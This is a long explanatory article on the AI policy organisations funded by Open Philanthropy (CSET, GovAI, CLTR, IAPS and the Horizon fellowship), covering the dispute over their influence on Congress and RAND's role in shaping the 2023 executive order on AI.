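# The founders of the AI policy organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, and the dispute over their influence

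## The funder, the founders and the organisations they built

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. From 2019 it paid to launch or enlarge organisations that advise governments on artificial intelligence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University in Washington. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed at Oxford and now works from London and Washington. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is an offshoot of the American research group Rethink Priorities. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for specialists to work in government offices. In 2023 Politico reported that this money had given one donor and the effective altruism movement unusual influence over AI policy in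 Washington, a claim people have argued about since.

Most of the money comes from a couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Asana, and his stake in the AI company Anthropic later became part of the dispute. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Since then its staff have investigated and recommended grants, which Good Ventures has normally funded. The communications director of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the organisation had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures for most of its history.

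The new name reflects a wider group of donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had given more than $4 billion since 2014, and that donors other than Good Ventures provided over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the outside money went mostly to global health. AI policy funding probably still depends on one couple and their advisers.

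Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy is closely linked to the movement and gives it grants, though its giving extends well beyond it. Open Philanthropy chooses causes by asking whether a problem is important, neglected and tractable, and CLTR names this test as the main idea it takes from effective altruism. Many effective altruists prioritise catastrophic risk from AI (mass death, loss of human control or extinction) over harms such as bias, fraud or lost privacy. Open Philanthropy likewise filed its AI grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", a branch of its work on global catastrophes.

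### CSET and what a founding grant does

A founding grant has to last long enough for senior people to leave secure posts, and the donor has to bet on a director and a subject because the organisation has no record to judge. CSET is the clearest case. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended giving Georgetown $55 million over five years to open the centre. Muehlhauser (2019) made the grant public that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Georgetown University said the money would create the largest centre for AI and policy in the United States.

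Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the public write-up of the grant. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI research kept moving fast. Government spending or regulation could then greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, but in 2019 nobody could foresee the details. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for good advice in advance instead of backing a particular rule.

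Open Philanthropy thought that people in national security cared too much about technological superiority. *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, takes the same view, and Open Philanthropy had also funded its publicity. Technological superiority does not prevent accidents or what Danzig calls emergent effects, such as an arms race, which come from a whole system rather than any single part of it. CSET promised nonpartisan analysis, and nothing in the write-up contradicts that, but Open Philanthropy hoped the government would take these dangers seriously and expected that well-advised officials would.

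Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about its reservations. It worried that advice might come too early to be useful, because the risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so prompt premature regulation, which could do harm. This second worry is surprising given the later charge that this network pushed Washington towards licensing, a rule that companies need government permission to develop the most powerful models. It is good evidence of what the funder thought in January 2019, but weak evidence of what it thought in 2023, because the technology and the funder's views may both have changed by then.

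Georgetown received the money and housed the centre, CSET, in its School of Foreign Service. CSET set its own goals, which included following technology abroad, writing briefings with practical options, and training people for "key roles within the policy community", so placing people was part of the plan from the beginning. Open Philanthropy described no right to approve studies or appointments, but it had a choice of director at the start and could later decide whether to renew its funding. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director left.

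That director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Before that, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, he had worked at places including Oxford, the World Bank and a centre for biosecurity. He co-led the White House's 2016 plan for AI research and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy checked his standing in off-the-record conversations with defence and intelligence leaders. It also believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and pointed to his years in global health. It called this combination of a respected security career and a shared outlook unique.

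Matheny himself made a shorter case for the centre. He told Georgetown that AI was a topic where "the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply", but gave no figures. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the centre as Washington's first think tank devoted entirely to security and emerging technology. That would support his claim, though the description is CSET's own.

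The founding team came mostly from government and universities. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science, and Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the first director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Between the two jobs, she studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI.

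Open Philanthropy made two more grants in 2021, $8 million in January and $38.9 million over three years in August. The entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, gives the increase as $42 million, but the two grants in the funder's database add up to $46.9 million, or $101.9 million with the founding grant. Matheny had left for the White House in March 2021, before the larger grant.

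Murdick later led the centre. CSET appointed Toner interim executive director from 2 September 2025, and by mid-2026 its *Our Team* page listed her without the word "interim". Toner, who now runs CSET, is a former employee of its founding donor, which she left more than six years ago.

CSET's best-known study of 2025 has little to do with catastrophic risk in the effective altruists' sense. Its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by China's military to identify the suppliers, and found newer commercial vendors alongside the old state contractors. *The Wall Street Journal* was the first to report the results. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, spoke at a conference based partly on the study, and CSET reports that the work informed congressional oversight of chip exports. In the same year the centre held a closed workshop on the automation of AI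 research, a subject much closer to the funder's concerns. This mix suggests that the funder did not want only work on its own concerns.

### GovAI

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI, which is older than CSET, in 2018, while he was an associate professor at Oxford. Dafoe, a political scientist, had taught at Yale and worked on peace between great powers. By GovAI's account, it succeeded a Yale research group from 2016 and an Oxford programme from 2017. It was first part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. It aims to help governments and AI companies make better decisions about the technology, through research and by training people to do such work.

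The first grant to GovAI by name in Open Philanthropy's database was $450,000 in 2020, to bring in two senior researchers and a postdoc. Open Philanthropy said at the time that a panel called the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. The panel's role directly links the effective altruism movement to a policy grant. The database entry doesn't establish who funded GovAI's earliest years, because money that reached the team through its host institute would not appear under GovAI's name.

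Dafoe has since become director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, and Ben Garfinkel now leads GovAI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) no longer lists Dafoe on the board, but it does list Toner, the head of CSET.

GovAI's most direct involvement in an official text was in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in the drafting and worked on the part about models that pose systemic risk. Other people drafted it too, and it is impossible to tell from his title alone which sentences he wrote. GovAI advises those who write rules for AI companies, and its staff have also advised the companies themselves on their safety frameworks, the documents in which a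 company sets limits on the risks it will accept.

Training has grown faster than GovAI's other work. Its fellows spend three months on a supervised research project at GovAI, whereas other programmes place specialists in government offices. In 2025 it took 81 people (74 according to the director's foreword) from some 18,000 applicants. The first Washington cohort started in October 2025, and a second ran from June to August 2026. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows from a range of professions, some new to the subject. By GovAI's count, about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Some have gone to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, and others to Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

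GovAI now wants to grow in Washington. In a mid-2026 job advertisement, *Head of US Policy*, GovAI said it had six researchers working on American policy and spoke of expanding to dozens of staff. It also planned a part-time course for congressional and executive branch staffers that autumn.

### CLTR and IAPS

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded CLTR, formerly called Alpenglow. Both had worked in the British government. Mercer, a lawyer by training, had run external affairs at the Department for International Development and written speeches in the Secretary of State's office, and Dannreuther had worked across seven departments. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge lists Mercer as CLTR's chief executive and Dannreuther as its director, in charge of its ties with academics. The founding year is unclear. CLTR writes on an undated page, which mentions ChatGPT,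 that it started "five years ago", and it had raised money by June 2022.

The founders complained that ministers always deal with the urgent before the important. CLTR offers government extra help with extreme risks, chiefly engineered pandemics and powerful AI. It had support from within the effective altruism movement well before Open Philanthropy's grant. EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate grantmaker, and $100,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, both by June 2022.

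Its report *Future Proof*, published in the wake of the Covid-19 pandemic, set out how Britain could prepare for such risks. Mercer and Dannreuther discussed it with Gregory Lewis, who had also worked on it, on the investor Matt Clifford's podcast. The circle around these organisations is small. CSER lists a report by the two founders and nine others, including Anderljung, GovAI board member Toby Ord, and Jade Leung, who is now the British Prime Minister's AI adviser.

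IAPS has no such founding pair. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* presents the launch as the parent organisation's own work and credits no individual. Peter Wildeford, who had run Rethink Priorities with his co-founder Marcus Davis since 2018, was the person most visibly associated with the new institute. When Wildeford stepped down as co-chief executive, Rethink Priorities announced that he would focus on AI and remain chief advisory executive of IAPS. The institute produces research with concrete recommendations on advanced AI, and quick briefings when officials need them.

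IAPS has no legal body of its own. Its parent, Rethink Priorities, is a registered charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor, receiving its money and running its administration, and IAPS answers to the charity's board. Like GovAI, IAPS also trains people. Calvin Duff, a senior fellow listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, spent ten years in the British Foreign Office and then held a fellowship at GovAI, where he studied how Chinese internet users discuss Western essays on AI.

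### How much of the money was Open Philanthropy's

Journalists and critics call all four organisations "Open Philanthropy-funded". The phrase is accurate each time and means something different each time.

| Organisation | Founders | Start | First listed grant from Open Philanthropy | Listed grants | Role of Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Jason Matheny | 2019 | January 2019 | $101.9m | Founding and main funder |
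| GovAI | Allan Dafoe | 2018, with roots in 2016 | 2020 | At least $15.8m | Later funder, probably the main one |
| CLTR | Angus Mercer, Sophie Dannreuther | By mid-2022 | August 2024 | £4m, plus up to £3m in matching | Late but large funder |
| IAPS | Rethink Priorities | By January 2024 | January 2024 | $3.7m | Early funder, share unknown |

Open Philanthropy's database lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, totalling about $13 million, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* adds $2.8 million. The awards listed for 2025 total $6.2 million, about half of the $11.9 million GovAI spent that year, though they may not all have paid for that year's spending. GovAI also names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy among its donors.

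CLTR had existed for at least two years when it received its grant from Open Philanthropy. In *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*, Open Philanthropy promised £4 million over three years and offered to match, pound for pound, up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. The offer rewarded CLTR for finding other donors, but if it raised the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would still provide £7 million of the resulting £10 million.

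Open Philanthropy's first grant to IAPS came close to when a founding grant would have. It gave $2.9 million for salaries and running costs in January 2024 and another $828,000 in April. Earlier grants to Rethink Priorities could have paid for the same staff without being listed under the institute's name.

CSET, by contrast, has come to rely less on Open Philanthropy. Its list of donors for 2025 does not include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, although the centre may still have been spending older grants. Google.org and an individual donor, Craig Falls, gave at least $1 million each. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave a six-figure sum, and Apple and Nvidia gave less. IAPS refuses money from companies to protect its independence. A think tank that does this depends more heavily on the few foundations that fund AI policy, while one that relies less on a single foundation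 may end up taking money from the firms whose products it studies.

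## Paying for specialists inside government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022 by Remco Zwetsloot and Joan Gass, finds specialists to work alongside government officials and pays their salaries. Within a year of its founding, these fellows were at the centre of the argument about Open Philanthropy's influence.

### How Horizon began

Zwetsloot, a political scientist, worked briefly as a contractor at OpenAI and then joined the team that launched CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped recruit staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that technical people without policy experience were risky to hire, and that it was often easier to teach a policy specialist some AI. He thought government was losing good people this way and knew of few programmes that would train them.

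He had no experience of running a nonprofit and no charity to receive donations, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis. Open Philanthropy (2022) spent $2,869,940 on the first group of 15 fellows, through grants to fellows and some of their hosts, plus running costs. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other research or advocacy groups, three to federal departments and agencies, and two to the Senate.

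On 13 October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described Horizon as a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created". Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said Horizon's people had started as Open Philanthropy consultants, until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently and always planned a separate organisation with several donors. These accounts are compatible. Zwetsloot may have run the fellowship independently, but it started with Open Philanthropy's money and under its name.

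Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, and its other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* put Good Ventures' donations for 2023 at $11.8 million, but Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists only $3.9 million in total contributions to Horizon that year. Horizon may have recorded a multi-year gift as income in the year the donor promised it, which is normal accounting for nonprofits.

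The Amado foundation gave Horizon $25,000 over two years, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings. Horizon received much more in 2024 through National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both manage money for donors who can stay anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2024 money, if any, came from Moskovitz and Tuna. When Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

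The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, that it had placed more than 80 fellows in full-time positions since 2022 and was preparing another 35, its largest group so far. Cause IQ lists Gass as Horizon's founder and managing director, and Michael Kratsios, who was chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, as a board member.

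### From application to office

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for applications to its 2027 fellowship group. Candidates answer written questions, have interviews and reference checks, and do a short paid work test. Selected candidates train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The training ends with a weekend in Washington.

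Fellows look for a host in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Offices can turn them down. Most placements begin in the summer and last a year, with a possible second term. Junior fellows serve six months and can go only to think tanks.

Horizon then pays salaries of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to fellows in a new senior grade. The senior fellows will typically lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. The host organisation, such as a senator's office, supervises and directs all of the work. Horizon therefore has most of its influence before the placement starts, when it chooses and trains people.

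Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation by the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, put the figure at 100% when Horizon had placed a little over 50 people. Few fellows had finished by then, and Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, but nobody seems to dispute that most fellows stay in policy or government. If the fellowship changes policy, it may do so mainly through these careers, which can last decades after Horizon stops paying.

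### What the law allows

Politico reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets nonprofits pay fellows in both federal agencies and Congress, and the Washington Examiner repeated the claim in 2025. The Act does allow this in agencies, but almost certainly not in Congress.

The Act allows a nonprofit to lend an employee to a "federal agency". In the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, that term covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. It does not include the House, the Senate, their committees or the offices of their members. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the bodies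 already listed.

Even an agency can use the IPA only if it certifies that the nonprofit is eligible, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006). One of the nonprofit's main functions must be to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The employee, the agency and the nonprofit sign a written agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by two more. The agency may reimburse the nonprofit for the employee's salary or leave the nonprofit to pay it.

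The employee must also have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the organisation that lends them. Horizon starts paying a salary only when the placement begins, so a new fellow seems unlikely to meet this requirement as a Horizon employee. Some agency placements may use another legal authority or another employer. In the first year, Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host required.

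Congress has its own rules for fellows, which the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, describes in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. The Senate bars fellows from working on issues that affect the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and the fellow's supervisor has to report who pays and how much. The House Ethics Manual, quoted in POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, has a broader rule that a fellow's duties should bring no "direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor or anyone else the fellow is affiliated with, beyond what the fellow learns. But the House does not require anyone to disclose the pay.

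POGO found that the Senate enforced its rules poorly. Of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 listed in the alumni directory of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), only 30% had both required forms on file. The forms also cover only the direct sponsor, so a Senate fellow can correctly name Horizon without anyone having to disclose who funds it.

Whether a Horizon fellow who works on AI breaks the Senate rule depends on how far back one traces the fellowship's funding. Horizon is not a company and takes no policy positions. Open Philanthropy has policy interests, but it isn't a company or an industry either. The rule clearly applies only if one treats Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic as the interest behind the fellowship. The House wording makes the critics' case easier, though they would still have to show a benefit to someone.

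### Benjamin Buchanan and the government's money

The best-documented IPA appointment in this dispute involved CSET, not Horizon. Jason Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021 and stayed until June 2022. While there, he brought in Benjamin Buchanan, the head of CSET's CyberAI project, to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits. Because Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's money, it was natural to suppose that the donor was paying a White House adviser.

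Records published in April 2026 contradict the claim that Open Philanthropy paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, at least for the arrangement they cover. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which show that Georgetown handled the payroll and the federal government repaid it at the end of each month.

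Open Philanthropy funded the centre where Buchanan had been working, and the man who hired him had been the centre's first director. This is evidence for a weaker claim, that the two men belonged to a network, and networks do affect who gets jobs.

The newspaper also noted that Buchanan helped to design limits on chip exports to China, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. But Anthropic wrote its letter in 2025, after Biden left office, and a company can support a policy without helping to make it. The newspaper acknowledged that the ties do not prove donors dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Senator Ted Cruz had complained about such appointments in 2024.

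### What Politico found, and the replies

Politico's article was mostly about Congress. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for developers of advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Politico also found current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

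Politico wrote, on indirect evidence, that the fellows appeared to be directly involved in writing AI bills. Open Philanthropy's page on the programme listed "drafting legislation" among the tasks of congressional fellows in general, and photographs showed the fellows of Rounds and Heinrich at a closed Senate forum on AI. Politico did not trace any provision of a bill to a fellow.

The offices' answers varied:

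- Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and said that the senator makes his own decisions.
- Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff.
- Young's office said that its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy.
- The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under the direction of policy staff.
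- An aide at Senate Commerce said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research.
- Rounds's office did not reply.

Blumenthal's case matters most because the fellow specialised in AI, had worked at OpenAI, and was placed with a senator who had his own AI bill. Having worked at OpenAI does not make someone its advocate, and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. A continuing financial interest would be more serious. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) required fellows to file a personal financial disclosure only if they earned at least $132,552. The standard Horizon salary in 2023 was $105,000, so Blumenthal's fellow probably did not have to file one.

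Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. He called Horizon's programme a conflict of interest and said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That wording goes too far, since Horizon is a nonprofit and most of its fellows did not come from AI companies with instructions to return. POGO also pays for congressional fellows, though it publishes their stipends and bars them from work that would benefit POGO.

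David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that using Horizon as an intermediary for the payments looked like an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked what people would think if the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paid for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that was independent only in name. This objection is better than Stretton's, because it would apply even if no fellow ever worked on a bill, and full disclosure would largely resolve it.

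Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, and that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks from AI. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consulting for it. He also denied that financial interests motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

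The answer about screening is hard to reconcile with the fellowship's early documents. In the first call for applicants, in 2021, Open Philanthropy said it would look for "sufficient alignment" with its "longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority.) The 2022 call dropped the word "longtermist" and asked for alignment with Open Philanthropy's priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. Politico found a document from August 2022 that said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

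The fellows who started in 2022 and 2023 came through those two calls, and they almost certainly include the people Politico was writing about. Zwetsloot may have correctly described Horizon's practice in October 2023, and a person can care about catastrophic risk as a subject while thinking the danger is small. But a programme that asks for alignment with its funder's priorities selects for something close to the funder's outlook, whoever reads the applications.

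### Retellings and comparisons

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter published within four days, was harsher, saying that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" across the capital. It left out Horizon and the replies, and repeated the mistake about the IPA and Congress. Critics had a fair complaint about how little Congress requires fellows to disclose, but "covertly" is hard to defend. Open Philanthropy had published profiles of the first fellows and named their hosts, including Heinrich's office, on its grant page. Politico had learned of the OpenAI connection from Horizon's own website.

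Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups do the same thing. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and AAAS has run science fellowships since 1973. Demand for these fellows is high. Open Philanthropy reported that TechCongress fellows received seven offers each in 2020, and that 100 offices were interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019. The comparison shows that Horizon's model is common, but not that it is safe. POGO described a fellow who worked on an energy bill while being paid $60,000 by the American Nuclear Society, an AAAS partner that publicly endorsed the bill. Politico found no link this close between a sponsor and a bill at Horizon.

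Unlike the other programmes, Horizon started with one dominant donor, which had a definite view of which risks matter. AAAS works with more than 30 partner organisations, whose interests vary. The programmes are not entirely separate, though. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

By 2025 the critics had turned from licensing to chip exports. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not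 respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

Horizon replied that hosts alone decide what fellows work on. A person close to the institute said that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The spread across parties makes it unlikely that Horizon is promoting one party's programme. It is weaker evidence on whether Horizon is promoting export controls, since they have supporters in both parties.

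A fellow's influence also depends on who else in the office understands the subject. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Staff in members' offices usually cover AI alongside several other subjects, so a specialist on a one-year placement may have more influence than the job title suggests. Moran, a Texas Republican, planned to recruit an AI fellow directly to his personal staff for the next Congress. Zwetsloot told Politico in 2023 that he hoped government would one day have enough of its own experts to make programmes like Horizon's unnecessary.

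## Jason Matheny, RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. The RAND Corporation helped to draft it. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the US government for about 75 years and runs four federally funded research centres. Jason Matheny, the first director of CSET, was RAND's chief executive, and Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring. The claim that Open Philanthropy's money shaped the order has more evidence than similar claims about other official texts in Washington.

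### Matheny at RAND

Matheny worked on technology and national security at the White House until June 2022, then moved to RAND. In March 2023 he warned a Senate committee that AI was advancing faster than government could reform itself (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). He said the companies driving AI often worked outside the national security system and employed most of the people able to assess the technology.

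In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Matheny asked the House Science Committee to make companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). He also wanted risk assessments before training, safety tests before release, and research into controls built into the chips.

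Politico reported that Matheny had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. His written testimony does not ask for it, but he may have backed it aloud. In the hearing transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another witness mentions an earlier conversation about "licensing versus registration". Matheny did tell members that developers of the largest models should have to test them before publishing them. He also suggested that any cloud provider with a federal contract should have to impose safety tests on all its customers, even those with no government work, which would come close to licensing without a new law.

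According to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023), Matheny wrote in The Washington Post in August 2023 that a federal regulator could "track and license large concentrations of AI chips". The article is his clearest public statement of support for licensing.

Open Philanthropy made two grants to RAND between the Senate and House hearings, $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on potential risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both. Such grants give the donor little control over any particular study, but Open Philanthropy did not need much because it had already backed Matheny at CSET, trusting his judgment and believing he shared its outlook.

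RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the grants did not affect its recommendations about long-term dangers from AI. RAND trains staff on conflicts of interest, screens projects, requires disclosure and names the funders of its published research. These rules are serious, but the rule on naming funders does not cover private memos to officials or testimony to Congress, which RAND does not count as a research publication. Much of RAND's advice on AI in 2023 took those two forms.

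### The licensing proposal of April 2023

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had managed research programmes at IARPA, which Matheny once ran, and had worked with Matheny in the White House. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties.

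Alstott stressed that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. Hiday confirmed to Politico that Alstott had sent the email, and said he had wanted discretion because the document was not final. That is a believable reason to keep a draft offline, but it fits less well with his sending it to 40 congressional staffers.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an undated document with no named author, is almost certainly this plan or a version of it. It contains the phrase that Politico quoted from Alstott's plan, about constraining "the proliferation" of dangerous technology, and a long list of threats that Alstott repeated almost word for word to the Senate that September.

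The plan called for licences at three stages:

- **Hardware.** Anyone gathering more than about 1,000 specialised AI chips would need a licence, and would have to secure the chips and report large training runs.
- **Creation.** A developer would need a licence for any training run just beyond the largest of the day, which the plan put at over $10 million. The developer would have to show that its methods reduced the chance of a model that could design weapons or escape as a computer worm.
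- **Proliferation.** An independent evaluation would come before release. The requirements would be stricter for models that anyone can download than for those that people use through a website.

The stages depend on one another. Anyone can upload a finished model anonymously, so a rule about release is hard to enforce unless the government already knows who is training models. It can't know that unless it knows who has the chips. Chips are the easiest of the three to track because they are physical objects, and in 2023 few organisations owned enough of them.

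Alstott, if he was the author, proposed that the government pursue three legal routes at once: conditions on federal funding, existing powers and new legislation. Matheny repeated the first proposal in his answer to the House committee two months later, including the comparison with the Common Rule, which protects people who take part in federally funded research. As an existing power, the author cited 50 USC 4555, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, and said that using it to track AI would be "novel, though credible".

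The $5.5 million grant probably didn't produce the plan, although the grant and the email both date from April 2023. The plan runs to several pages and had already circulated in Congress by the 19th. Open Philanthropy more likely funded an organisation whose leading people on AI already thought this way.

### From testimony to executive order

Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on 19 September 2023 in his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023). Dewey Murdick, then head of CSET, also testified. Senator Mitt Romney said that what he had heard from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Biden signed the executive order six weeks later.

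Section 4.2 of the order covered what it called dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Companies developing them, or intending to, had to keep the government informed about three matters:

- their training work and how they protected it
- who held the model weights (the learned parameters) and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm

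Senator Ted Cruz later wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The texts are not that close.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners report clusters of over 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Made owners report large clusters, defined by computing power. Told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers only | Close on reporting, partial on the rest |
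| Developers protect models trained with over 10^26 operations from theft | Used the same threshold, but only made developers report their security measures | Partial |
| Independent assessors review models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Made developers report red-team results, with no power to stop a release | Weak |
| Companies and government get a safe harbour in which to share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour | None |
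| Sellers of synthetic genes, and of machines that make them, check their customers | Included customer checks in a screening framework, and told agencies to make the researchers they fund buy from suppliers that follow it | Partial |
| Suppliers screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Used the same framework and funding condition, without setting a length | Partial |

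Five of the six recommendations have some counterpart in the order, but the order adopted none of them in full. It mostly replaced requirements to make AI safe with requirements to tell the government about it.

Even a perfect match would not prove that the White House copied Alstott's testimony. An order that long takes months to write, so much of the text probably existed before 19 September. The 10^26 threshold was already in Matheny's June testimony. Alstott may have been telling the Senate in public what RAND was telling the White House in private. In that case, the similarity would reflect RAND's influence, but that influence would not have come through his testimony.

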